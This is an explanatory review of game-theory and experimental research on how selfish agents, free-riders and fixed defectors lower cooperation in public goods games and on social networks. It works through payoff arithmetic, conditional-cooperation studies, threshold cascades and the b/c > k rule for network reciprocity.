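# Effects of selfish agents on collective behaviour in social networks

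## What counts as a selfish agent, and what harm can it do in a network?

In game theory, a selfish agent acts only for its own payoff. It may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Researchers study how selfish agents in a social network affect the whole group when each member deals only with the few others it has ties to. Most findings come from evolutionary game theory and from laboratory experiments with people. Researchers have recently begun to run the same games with populations of AI language models.

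The basic harm occurs even without a network. Six people hold 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. An experimenter multiplies the pot by 2.4 and splits it equally among the six. If everyone puts in everything, the pot of 60 becomes 144 and each person leaves with 24. If one person puts in nothing, the pot of 50 becomes 120 and everyone receives 20, so that person ends with 30. Free-riding, which means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing, has gained that person 6 points. The other five lose 4 points each, so the group is 14 points worse off.

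Whatever the others do, a player gains more by keeping a point, which is worth 1, than by putting it in the pot, which returns only 2.4/6 = 0.4 points to that player. If all six keep everything, each finishes with 10 points instead of the 24 they would have if everyone contributed everything.

### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, though all are better off if all cooperate. The smallest version, with two players, is the prisoner's dilemma. In its donation form, which *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs* uses to define cooperation in general, a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. Two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns *b* and leaves the cooperator with −*c*. Whatever the other player does, defecting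 earns exactly *c* more than cooperating. Many results about networks depend on the benefit-to-cost ratio, *b/c*.

The six-person example is a public goods game, which *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) describes as the generalization of the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. It is a dilemma only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. If the multiplier is below 1, contributing reduces the total, so nobody should do it. If it is above the number of players, players get back more than a point for each point they contribute, so a purely selfish player would put in everything.

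Selfish agents behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma than in two neighbouring games, the stag hunt and hawk-dove. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, then vary what a lone defector gets (*T*) and what a lone cooperator gets (*S*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* is above 1 and *S* is below 0. If *T* drops below 1 while *S* stays negative, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other. If *T* is above 1 and *S* is above 0, the game is hawk-dove, and each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

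### The payoff on a network

In a network, a player's return comes from its own neighbourhood and not from the whole population. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, give player *i* the payoff

$$\pi_i = (e_i - x_i) + \frac{a}{k+1}\Big(x_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j\Big)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the player's endowment (10 points) and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the player's contribution, so the first bracket is the number of points kept. The multiplier is *a*, *k* is the player's degree (its number of ties), and *N*(*i*) is the set of its *k* neighbours. The second bracket is the sum of the contributions from the player and its neighbours. The player receives *a* times this sum, divided by *k* + 1.

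Suri and Watts placed 24 people in networks where everyone had five neighbours and each contributed point returned 0.4, so every participant faced the six-person game above. If one person withholds 10 points, their five neighbours lose 4 points each and the other eighteen people lose nothing directly. Those eighteen can be harmed only if neighbours change their own behaviour in response to what they have seen.

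Many theoretical models use a wider payoff. In *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022), every agent hosts a game with all its neighbours and also plays in each game its neighbours host, so an agent with five ties plays six games at once. *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (2024) compares the two definitions and points out that the wider one makes an agent's payoff depend on its neighbours' neighbours too. A free-rider then lowers the payoffs of agents it has no tie with, even before anyone reacts to it. Results from the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are called public goods games on a network.

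### Three kinds of agent that may defect

Everyday language would call anyone who keeps all 10 points selfish. The same empty contribution can come from three quite different agents.

A *selfish agent* considers only its own payoff, but it can still cooperate when doing so raises that payoff. This usually happens because the players will meet again. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simple learning algorithms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector earned 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. Two cooperators earned *R* each, set at 32, 40 or 48. The researchers also varied the discount factor δ, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. If the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating throughout is worth *R*/(1 − δ), while defecting now is worth 50 once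 and 25 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if δ is at least (50 − *R*)/25, which is 0.72 when *R* is 32 and 0.08 when *R* is 48.

With δ at 0.5, the algorithms practically never cooperated. When both δ and *R* were high they cooperated often, though at the standard settings never in more than 60 percent of rounds. At δ = 0.75 and *R* = 32, where the condition just holds, they always defected. A selfish agent can therefore learn to cooperate, but may fail to even where cooperation would benefit it. People also cooperate for selfish reasons. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens separated the motives of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the most common motive was strategic.

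Evolutionary models usually replace learning with payoff-biased imitation, in which agents copy the behaviour of others who earn more. In Cardillo and Masuda's version, an agent earning π<sub>X</sub> compares itself with another earning π<sub>Y</sub> and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_Y-\pi_X)}}$$

where β sets how much payoffs count. At equal payoffs the choice is a coin toss. With β at 10, an agent copies someone who earns 0.3 more about 95 percent of the time. The ordinary agents in such a model are all alike. None is selfish by character, and what spreads or dies out is selfish *behaviour*. An imitator can also take up cooperation because its cooperating neighbours happen to be doing well, in a spot where an agent that worked out its best reply would defect.

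A *fixed defector* never cooperates, whatever others do and however little it earns. It is one kind of committed agent, an agent that always takes the same action. Suri and Watts created fixed defectors by having a computer play four of the 24 positions and contribute zero in every round; in other sessions the computer contributed all 10 points. A fixed defector need not be selfish, because it defects even when cooperating would earn it more, as in a stag hunt among cooperators.

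A *conditional cooperator* cooperates more when its neighbours cooperate more. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, devised the standard method for identifying such people, and Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, applied it to 140 students in Zurich. Each student had 20 tokens and three partners, and filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Fifty-five percent gave more as the others gave more. Twenty-three percent were free-riders, who entered zero for every amount. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10 percent fitted no type. When the same students played ten rounds in changing groups, contributions fell in all six sessions, although fewer than a quarter of the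 students were free-riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern.

The behaviour is well established, but the motive behind it is still in dispute. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* reports that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, that most players showed confusion about the game even with computerised partners, and that more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible. On that reading, many apparent conditional cooperators are selfish people still working out the rules. Fischbacher and Gächter made every participant answer ten control questions correctly before starting, but passing a quiz may not rule out confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024),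 in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to a study in which 74 percent of subjects got a comprehension question wrong after passing one.

Interpreting later results requires distinguishing selfish agents, conditional cooperators and fixed defectors, because they respond to different things. Suppose half the members of a group have stopped contributing. If they are selfish agents, a longer future together or a larger return on contributions may lead them to start again. Conditional cooperators will start again if enough of their neighbours do. Fixed defectors will not respond to any of these changes, so the group can only limit their contact with everyone else. Counting defectors doesn't show which type they are. It also doesn't show how many people were selfish to begin with, because "a few egoists can induce a large number of altruists to defect",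 as Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) write in *The nature of human altruism*. They add that in other environments a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate.

### Shapes of network

An agent's degree is the number of ties it has, and an agent with far more ties than most is a hub. Clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that have a tie with each other. An agent with five neighbours has ten such pairs, so if four of them have a tie, its clustering is 0.4. The network's clustering is the average over all agents. Modularity is high when a network divides into communities with many ties inside and few between, like four offices whose staff work together all day and speak to the other offices once a week.

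| Network | Picture | Degrees | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Six people around a table, each dealing with all the others | Equal, and as high as possible | 1 |
| Regular lattice | A ring of people, each dealing with the nearest two on each side | Equal | High (0.5 in this ring) |
| Small-world | The same ring after a few people swap a nearby partner for one across the circle | Nearly equal | Somewhat lower, with shorter routes between distant people |
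| Random | A lottery that draws pairs of people and gives each pair a tie | Scattered around an average | Near zero in a large group |
| Scale-free | An airline map, with many small airports and a handful of enormous ones | Very unequal | Usually low |

The usual baseline is a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and which behaves like a very large complete network. In a regular network, all agents have the same degree, but clustering can be high or low. *NetworkGames* (2025), which places language-model agents on several kinds of network, attributes the cooperation on its regular networks to their high clustering. Cardillo and Masuda's "random regular" networks have hardly any clustering because their ties are drawn by chance. Suri and Watts kept every degree at five and varied only the arrangement, from four separate groups of six (clustering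 1.00) through a ring of loosely joined groups (0.60) to a random regular network (0.09).

Claims about hubs, the agents with the most ties in a scale-free network, depend partly on how a model counts payoffs. Cardillo and Masuda grow their scale-free networks by adding agents one at a time, each more likely to attach to agents that already have many ties. The resulting hubs play far more games than other agents. Some models add up all of an agent's payoffs, while others, such as *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025), divide the total by the agent's weighted number of games. Models also differ in whether an agent bears the full cost in every game or spreads one fixed cost over all of them. Cardillo and Masuda found that switching from sums to averages changed their results on scale-free networks but left them much the same on random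 and random regular networks.

### Measures of harm

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, which is either the share of choices that are cooperative or the average contribution as a share of the endowment. Where experimenters have planted committed agents, the rate should cover only the others, as it does in Cardillo and Masuda's work. Otherwise, four planted defectors among 24 players would lower the rate even if they had no effect on how the others behaved.

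Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) rescales it so that 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 is the best. In the six-person example, the total ranges from 60 to 144, and one free-rider lowers it to 130, or 0.83 on that scale. This equals the share of agents who contribute, five out of six, because each contributed point in this kind of public goods game adds the same 1.4 points to the total.

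The two measures diverge when agents share a resource, because what they take today changes what is available tomorrow. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of the resource game GovSim in which a pool holds up to 100 units. After the agents harvest each round, the remainder doubles, up to the cap, and the pool collapses once it falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds. If five agents take 10 units each, the remaining 50 doubles back to 100, and they can repeat this every round. If one of them takes 30 instead, the pool drops to 30 and recovers only to 60, and the next round's demand for 70 empties it. The over-harvester ends with at most 60 units, instead of the 120 it would have received by taking 10 each round. A selfish agent that could see two rounds ahead would avoid over-harvesting, while a fixed defector would do it anyway.

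Researchers also measure survival in such games, in ways that are easy to confuse. *Theory of Scene* reports the number of rounds the pool lasts as a percentage of 12. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which defines the measures for GovSim, uses "survival rate" for the proportion of runs that last all 12 rounds. If half the runs last all 12 rounds and half collapse after two, the first method gives 58 percent and the second gives 50. Neither measure shows how much each agent received. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argues that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives, and reports equality and sustainability alongside total reward.

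The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that changes the behaviour of the whole group. Cardillo and Masuda tested for it by placing agents that always cooperate in a well-mixed population of 10,000. In one stag hunt, these agents had almost no effect until they made up about 15 percent of the population, after which all the others cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same copying rule, they had little effect at any share up to one half, so a group need not have a critical fraction.

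## How can a few selfish agents lower everyone's cooperation?

A selfish agent can lower a group's cooperation in four ways. It withholds its own contribution, conditional cooperators give less in response, neighbours copy it because it earns more, or the group loses something that only works when enough members cooperate.

### The missing contribution

In the six-person game, one free-rider leaves each of the other five with 4 fewer points, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of free-riders. If one agent in six gives nothing, contributions fall by a sixth. Any larger fall means that other agents have changed their behaviour too.

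### Withdrawal by conditional cooperators

Suppose three people in a group of four each give what their partners gave on average in the last round, and the fourth never gives anything. The three start by giving 8 tokens each. Each sees two partners giving 8 and one giving nothing, an average of 5.3, and so gives 5.3 in the next round. Their contributions shrink by a third every round and are close to 1 after five rounds. If the fourth person had also started at 8 and matched the others, all four would have kept giving 8.

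Retaliation through a common pot also hurts cooperators. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) points out that nobody in a group game can withhold cooperation from one member without affecting the rest. In the six-person game, a contributor who answers a free-rider by keeping 10 points takes 4 points from the free-rider and a total of 16 from the four others, who had contributed in full. Those four then have a reason to contribute less too.

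Most people only partly match what others give, and Fischbacher and Gächter found that this alone can bring contributions down. In each of the ten rounds, their students reported what they expected their partners to give. A new expectation was roughly 0.57 times the old one plus 0.42 times what the partners had just given. In simulations of the sessions, contributions stayed near the starting level of 8 tokens out of 20 when players gave exactly what they expected others to give. Contributions fell when players followed the students' own tables of conditional contributions, and they fell much as they had in the laboratory when players also updated their expectations as the students had.

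The students' tables average out to a simple line:

$$\text{own contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{average contribution of the others}$$

If everyone follows this line and expects the last round to repeat itself, contributions fall from 8 to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle near 1.7. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that the presence of free-riders "just speeds up the decline". But their average includes the zeros of the 32 students who never gave anything. Without those students, the line is about 1.24 + 0.55 times the others' average, and contributions first fall from 8 to 5.6, then eventually settle near 2.8. By these calculations, free-riders make contributions fall further as well as faster.

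Because Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, they could not follow how one selfish member affects the same partners over time. For *One bad apple?* (2014), de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel first identified selfish people and conditional cooperators, then assigned them to groups. A preliminary draft, *One Bad Apple* (2009), describes 102 participants in groups of three that stayed together for 15 rounds and had between zero and three selfish members. The published article reports that selfish players contributed less and lowered the contributions of conditional cooperators, more so when there were more selfish players. Telling participants which types were in their group did not change these results. The draft put more emphasis on conditional cooperators disappointing one another, because contributions fell even in groups without a selfish member. Both can be true, because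 a decline can start without selfish members and still be worse with them.

A much larger experiment shows how early behaviour can affect a group's later cooperation. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras a round, and the experimenters doubled the players' contributions before sharing them out. Average contributions fell only slightly, from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. But after the third round, contributions separated into a low and a high cluster, and few players later moved between them. When about 60 percent of players gave above the average in the early rounds, cooperation was very likely to be high at the end. The number of complete free-riders rose from 165 to 224, while the number giving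 less than 6 lempiras rose from 1,064 to 1,341, so most of the decline came from people who gave less but did not stop giving.

Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when the rest of the group gave one lempira less, a player gave about one lempira less in the next round. That is a much stronger response than the 0.425 in Zurich, and would help explain why early differences lasted. One of their methods uses contributions from earlier rounds to predict those of the previous round, and assumes that the earlier rounds affect current contributions only through the previous one. If players remember the earlier rounds, the estimate may be too high.

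The main challenge to the withdrawal account comes from Burton-Chellew and Guérin's *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They put 616 people at the University of Lausanne into fixed groups of four for nine rounds and varied what they saw after each round. Giving fell from 47 to 29 percent of points among people who saw only their partners' contributions, and from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw only their own earnings. Adding earnings to the information about partners made the decline faster, although anyone who understood the game could have worked the earnings out. Compared with seeing nothing, seeing partners' contributions sped up the decline by 0.9 percentage points a round, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 slower to 2.17 faster, which is consistent with either a modest withdrawal effect or none.

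The players in *One bad apple?* and in Honduras saw their own earnings, so their contributions may have fallen partly because they were learning the rules. But someone who is only learning the rules has no obvious reason to cut back further when there are more selfish partners. The result in *One bad apple?* is therefore the better evidence that selfish members cause others to withdraw. Withdrawal can also come from self-interest rather than a sense of fairness. *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments* models reciprocity as self-interested, with players investing according to their partners' reputations, and still predicts that grouping cooperative people together raises their contributions and sometimes sustains them.

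Withdrawal may also be hard to reverse. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that a significant fraction of conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors during a repeated social dilemma, while the opposite change was rare. If that is typical, removing the selfish member who set off a decline would not make everyone cooperate again.

### Copying the free-rider

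Payoff-biased imitation can spread defection even if nobody feels let down, because a free-rider always earns more than the contributors who share its pot. In the six-person game, earnings change as follows when members switch one by one from giving 10 points to giving none:

| Free-riders | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | – | 144 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 130 |
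| 2 | 16 | 26 | 116 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 102 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 88 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 74 |
| 6 | – | 10 | 60 |

Free-riders earn 10 points more than contributors in every row, so the incentive to free-ride never weakens. Under Cardillo and Masuda's copying rule with β at 0.1, a contributor who compares itself with a free-rider copies it 73 percent of the time. But as free-riding spreads, a free-rider's earnings fall from 30 points to 10. If the six always copy someone richer, they end up with less than half of what they had when everyone contributed.

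On a network, free-riders do not always earn more than contributors. A contributor also receives income from people the free-rider never meets, so a contributor with generous neighbours can earn more than a free-rider whose neighbours have all stopped giving.

There is little evidence that people copy richer free-riders in this way. In the Lausanne experiment, contributions fell even though participants never saw their partners' earnings. They could learn only from their own returns, which may lower cooperation even without a selfish neighbour to imitate.

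### Thresholds and shared resources

Some shared goods have no value unless contributions reach a minimum. Suppose the pot in the six-person game returns points only if it holds at least 50, and contributors lose what they put in if it falls short. One free-rider does no more harm than before, because the other five still contribute 50 points in total and each earns 20. A second free-rider reduces the pot to 40, so it returns nothing, leaving the four remaining contributors with 0 points each and the two free-riders with 10 each. The second free-rider therefore reduces each remaining contributor's earnings by 20 points, compared with 4 if there were no minimum.

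A selfish agent and a fixed defector behave differently near such a threshold. When exactly five people contribute, anyone who stops gets 10 points instead of 20, so a selfish contributor keeps contributing. A fixed defector would not contribute even then. Once the pot has failed, a selfish agent has no reason to be the first to resume, because contributing 10 points alone achieves nothing.

Selfish use can also destroy a shared resource permanently. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* describes how overfishing can wipe out a species when each self-centred user prefers a certain gain now to an uncertain one later and expects everyone else to do the same. It contrasts this with public television in Germany, which people can watch without paying the fee they owe. If many stop paying, the fee will probably rise for the rest, but watching does not use up the programmes.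 Once a fish stock has died out, later cooperation cannot bring it back.

### When a minority decides the outcome

Fehr and Fischbacher noted that a few egoists or a few altruists can sway the rest of a group. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006), Camerer and Fehr argue that a minority prevails if its behaviour gives the majority an incentive to act the same way.

The distinction between strategic complements and strategic substitutes helps show when a few selfish agents can lower everyone's cooperation. Actions are complements if cooperating becomes more attractive as more agents cooperate, and substitutes if it becomes less attractive.

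In a stag hunt, an agent gains more from cooperating, relative to defecting, when more of its partners cooperate. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 0.8 and cooperating alone −0.8. If a share *p* of an agent's partners cooperate, cooperating earns *p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 0.8*p*, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Consider a large well-mixed population in which some agents always defect and all the selfish agents start by cooperating. If the constant defectors make up less than 20 percent of the population, the selfish agents still do better by cooperating. Above 20 percent, every selfish agent does better by defecting, and cooperation ends.

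Hawk-dove is a game of substitutes. Mutual cooperation still earns 1 and mutual defection 0, but defecting alone earns 1.5 and cooperating alone earns 0.5. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, cooperating earns *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and defecting earns 1.5*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is below 0.5. Selfish agents therefore settle where half the population cooperates. If 20 percent become fixed defectors, cooperation becomes more attractive to the remaining 80 percent, who cooperate more until the overall share returns to half. If the 20 percent always cooperate instead, the others cooperate less, and the overall share is again half.

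Both examples support the argument, but the ordinary public goods game fits neither description. In the six-person game, a player who keeps a point gains 0.6 points whatever the others do. A selfish minority can still lower the whole group's cooperation if conditional cooperators care about more than money, or if players expect to meet again. The same could happen if players misunderstand the rules. In the Lausanne experiment, 72 percent of participants wrongly thought that the most profitable contribution always or sometimes depended on what the others gave.

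A cooperative minority gains influence when players move in turn. Suppose the second player in a donation game sees the first player's choice before replying. A share *q* of second players are conditional cooperators, who return cooperation for cooperation, and the rest always defect. A selfish first player who cooperates loses *c* and receives *b* with probability *q*, so cooperating is the better choice if *q* is above *c/b*. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, every selfish first player will cooperate if just over a third of second players are conditional cooperators. If the same people chose simultaneously and never met again, the selfish ones would all defect, and conditional cooperators who expected this would defect too.

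In experiments with public goods games, a minority of players has also raised cooperation. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that consistent contributors led others to contribute more often and in larger amounts.

### A cascade worked by hand

Suri and Watts describe a common rule in theories of conditional cooperation, under which an agent cooperates if enough of its neighbours did so in the last round. Suppose that ten agents have all been cooperating, and that each continues only if more than half of its neighbours cooperated in the last round. Agent 0 then starts defecting in every round, whatever its neighbours do.

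On a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so "more than half" means both. In the first round after the change, agents 1 and 9 each have only one cooperating neighbour, so they defect. Agents 2 and 8 follow in the second round, 3 and 7 in the third, and 4 and 6 in the fourth. Agent 5, on the far side, defects in the fifth. All nine have stopped cooperating, and none will start again, because each always has a defector on the side nearer agent 0.

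On a complete network, each agent has nine neighbours and cooperates only if at least five of them do. With four fixed defectors, every other agent sees five cooperators and keeps cooperating. Adding a fifth defector reduces that number to four, so all the remaining cooperators defect in the next round.

If the rule is changed to "at least half", a single defector on the ring no longer causes others to defect, because agents 1 and 9 still have one cooperating neighbour out of two. Any two adjacent ordinary agents can keep each other cooperating indefinitely, so ending all cooperation takes five fixed defectors in alternate places. Five in a row convert nobody. On the complete network the change makes no difference, since half of nine is 4.5 and both rules require five cooperating neighbours.

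| Rule | Fixed defectors needed to end all cooperation on the ring | Needed on the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1 | 5 |
| At least half | 5, in alternate places | 5 |

The number of selfish agents is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. One defector makes up half of an agent's neighbours on the ring but only a ninth on the complete network, and whether that is enough to stop the agent cooperating depends on its tolerance. The agents' initial behaviour also matters. Suri and Watts note that the argument that conditional cooperators reinforce each other assumes they begin by cooperating. If all ten agents had started by defecting, either rule would have kept them defecting, even without a selfish agent.

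Threshold agents also respond all or nothing, so defection spreads around the ring without weakening. Suri and Watts question whether people in social dilemmas influence one another so strongly. If people on the ring followed the average response found in Zurich, someone whose neighbour gave 10 tokens less would at first give about 2.1 tokens less, the next person about 0.45 less, and the one after that less than 0.1. If people matched their neighbours exactly, one fixed defector would eventually reduce contributions around the whole ring to zero, though it would take dozens of rounds. How far selfish behaviour spreads thus depends on how strongly each agent reacts to its neighbours. Researchers have tested this by planting free-riders in networks of people and by mixing selfish AI models with cooperative ones.

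## When do fixed ties stop selfish behaviour from spreading?

In a well-mixed population, a defector earns more than a cooperator, so agents who copy higher earners end up defecting. With fixed ties, agents deal with and copy the same few neighbours, so cooperators can end up mostly among cooperators, and defectors mostly among defectors. A cooperator can then earn more than a nearby defector. The tendency of cooperators to survive for this reason is called network reciprocity, and it doesn't require memory, reputation or punishment.

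### Clusters on a lattice

In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hauert credits the finding to a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which agents played the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, where they earned from one another and defectors could profit only at the edge.

A simple example shows how fixed ties can stop defection from spreading. Every agent on a large square lattice plays the donation game with its four neighbours, where cooperating gives a neighbour a benefit *b* of 5 at a cost *c* of 1 to the cooperator. After each round, every agent simultaneously copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Everyone cooperates and earns 16 until one agent switches to defection. It earns 20, while its four neighbours drop to 11 and copy it. The original defector is now surrounded by defectors and earns nothing. The four new defectors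 each have three cooperating neighbours and earn 15. But every cooperator next to them also has a neighbour who is surrounded by cooperators and earns 16, so it keeps cooperating and defection spreads no further than these five agents.

If *b* is 3, the four new defectors earn 9 and a cooperator with no defecting neighbours earns only 8, so eight more agents defect in the next round. The spread stops at five defectors only if 4*b* − 4*c* is larger than 3*b*, which means a benefit-to-cost ratio above 4.

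The shape of a cluster matters too. On a straight edge, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3*b* − 4*c*, while the defector facing it earns *b*, so the cooperator earns more if *b/c* is above 2. A cooperator at the corner of a square block has only two cooperating neighbours, so *b/c* must be above 4. EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials, also describes clusters as able to expand along straight edges but vulnerable at corners and along rugged edges.

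Fixed ties protect cooperation much less when agents see less and their choices depend partly on chance. In Hauert's simulations on a lattice of 10,000 agents, each agent compared its earnings with those of one random neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the agent copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators died out unless the benefit of cooperation was more than about 14 times the cost. Near that limit, small clusters of cooperators moved through a population of defectors, sometimes merging or splitting.

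### The b/c rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) looked for a general condition in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. In their main model, one random agent at a time dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy with their own strategy. Each neighbour's chance of filling it is proportional to its fitness, 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, where *w* is the strength of selection. Biologists call this death-birth updating. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets it socially, as a random agent reconsidering its strategy and choosing among its neighbours' strategies, favouring those that earn more.

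Suppose that one cooperator appears at a random position among *N* − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no effect, its strategy would take over the whole population with probability 1/*N*. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, on a network where everyone has *k* neighbours, this happens when

$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

Under the same condition, a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is below 1/*N*, so fixed ties work against the spread of selfish behaviour.

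The rule is easiest to check on a ring, where *k* is 2. Suppose an agent dies at the boundary between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, leaving a cooperator on one side and a defector on the other. Both received the same benefit from the dead agent. The cooperator also receives *b* from its other neighbour, a fellow cooperator, and bears a total cost of 2*c* for helping both its neighbours. The defector has no costs and receives nothing from its other neighbour, who is also a defector. The cooperator is therefore more likely to fill the vacancy if *b* is above 2*c*.

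On other networks, clusters break into complicated shapes, and Ohtsuki and colleagues had to approximate. They tracked only the share of cooperators, *p*, and how often neighbours have the same strategy, a method called pair approximation. Let *q*<sub>C|C</sub> be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and *q*<sub>C|D</sub> the chance that a defector's neighbour does. If *w* is small, payoffs change *p* only slowly, while copying quickly sorts agents into local groups. The two chances then settle at a fixed distance from each other:

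$$q_{C|C} - q_{C|D} = \frac{1}{k-1}$$

With four neighbours and 10 percent cooperators, *q*<sub>C|C</sub> is 0.4 and *q*<sub>C|D</sub> is about 0.07. When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy, each has three other neighbours. On average, 1.2 of the cooperator's neighbours and 0.2 of the defector's are cooperators. The difference is exactly one for any *k* and *p*. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit but bears *k* costs, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by *b* − *ck* on average.

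In the last step, they treated changes in *p* as a random walk with a slight push in the direction of *b* − *ck*. For a large population, Hauert gives the resulting probability that one cooperator takes over as

$$\rho_C \approx \frac{1}{N} + w\,\frac{N-1}{2N}\,(b - ck)$$

With 100 agents, four neighbours each, *b* = 6, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.001, a lone cooperator has a 1.1 percent chance of spreading cooperation to the whole network, compared with 1 percent if payoffs had no effect. A lone defector's chance of spreading defection is 0.9 percent. Selection therefore favours cooperation only slightly, and nearly all lone cooperators still disappear.

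The derivation assumes death-birth updating, a population much larger than *k* and weak selection (a *w* close to zero), meaning that the game has only a small influence on whom an agent copies. Weak selection would correspond to a β near zero in Cardillo and Masuda's copying rule, at which agents copy richer and poorer neighbours almost equally often. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million simulations per setting, with 100 or 500 agents and *w* at 0.01, and the results agreed well with the rule. A ratio above *k* was necessary but not always sufficient, and the fit was worst on networks where the number of ties was high and varied between agents. They also suggested testing the rule on people, which experimenters have since done.

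### Small and densely connected networks

In a small population, the benefit must be larger. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact threshold for a network of *N* agents with *k* neighbours each, still under weak selection and death-birth updating:

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}$$

| Neighbours per agent | Threshold with 100 agents | With 1,000 agents | In a very large population |
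|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 | 4 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 | 10 |
| 50 | None | 55.4 | 50 |

With 100 agents and 50 neighbours each, the denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Each cooperator helps half the population, including many of its competitors. With even more ties, the threshold is negative, so selection can favour spite, where an agent lowers its own payoff to harm others.

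*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) reports that the threshold for a single cooperator also applies to any number of cooperators placed at random. It stays the same if all cooperators and defectors swap places, so it applies equally to a few defectors among cooperators. Deliberate placement can change the threshold in small networks. Putting a second cooperator next to the first lowers it, but in some arrangements adding cooperators raises it. As the network grows, the threshold approaches *k* for every arrangement.

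### The general formula

Allen and colleagues extended the analysis to any network, including those with ties of unequal strength. They trace strategies backwards in time. Each agent took its strategy from a neighbour, who took it from another neighbour, and so on, which makes the strategy's history a random walk through the network. If the walks of two agents meet, the agents got their strategy from the same source. The longer two walks take to meet on average, the more time the two agents spend with different strategies.

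Let *t<sub>n</sub>* be the average meeting time for agents at the two ends of an *n*-step random walk. A cooperator's rivals for a vacancy are two steps away, because they are neighbours of the same vacant position. The cooperator always pays *c*, while a rival pays only when it cooperates too, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to *t*<sub>2</sub>. The cooperator's benefits come from neighbours one step away. The rival's come from agents three steps away from the cooperator, who are less likely to share its strategy. The extra benefit is proportional to *t*<sub>3</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>, and the threshold is

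$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1}$$

For 100 agents with four neighbours each, *t*<sub>1</sub> is 99, *t*<sub>2</sub> is 98 and *t*<sub>3</sub> is 122, so *t*<sub>2</sub>/(*t*<sub>3</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) is 98/23, or 4.26, as before. With 50 neighbours each, *t*<sub>3</sub> falls to 99, the same as *t*<sub>1</sub>. A cooperator's neighbours are then no more likely to cooperate than its rival's neighbours, so clustering gives it no advantage.

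A computer can find the meeting times for any network by solving a set of linear equations. The result is exact only under weak selection, though simulations matched it well when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 percent. For stronger selection, no efficient general method can exist unless P = NP, contrary to a central assumption of computer science.

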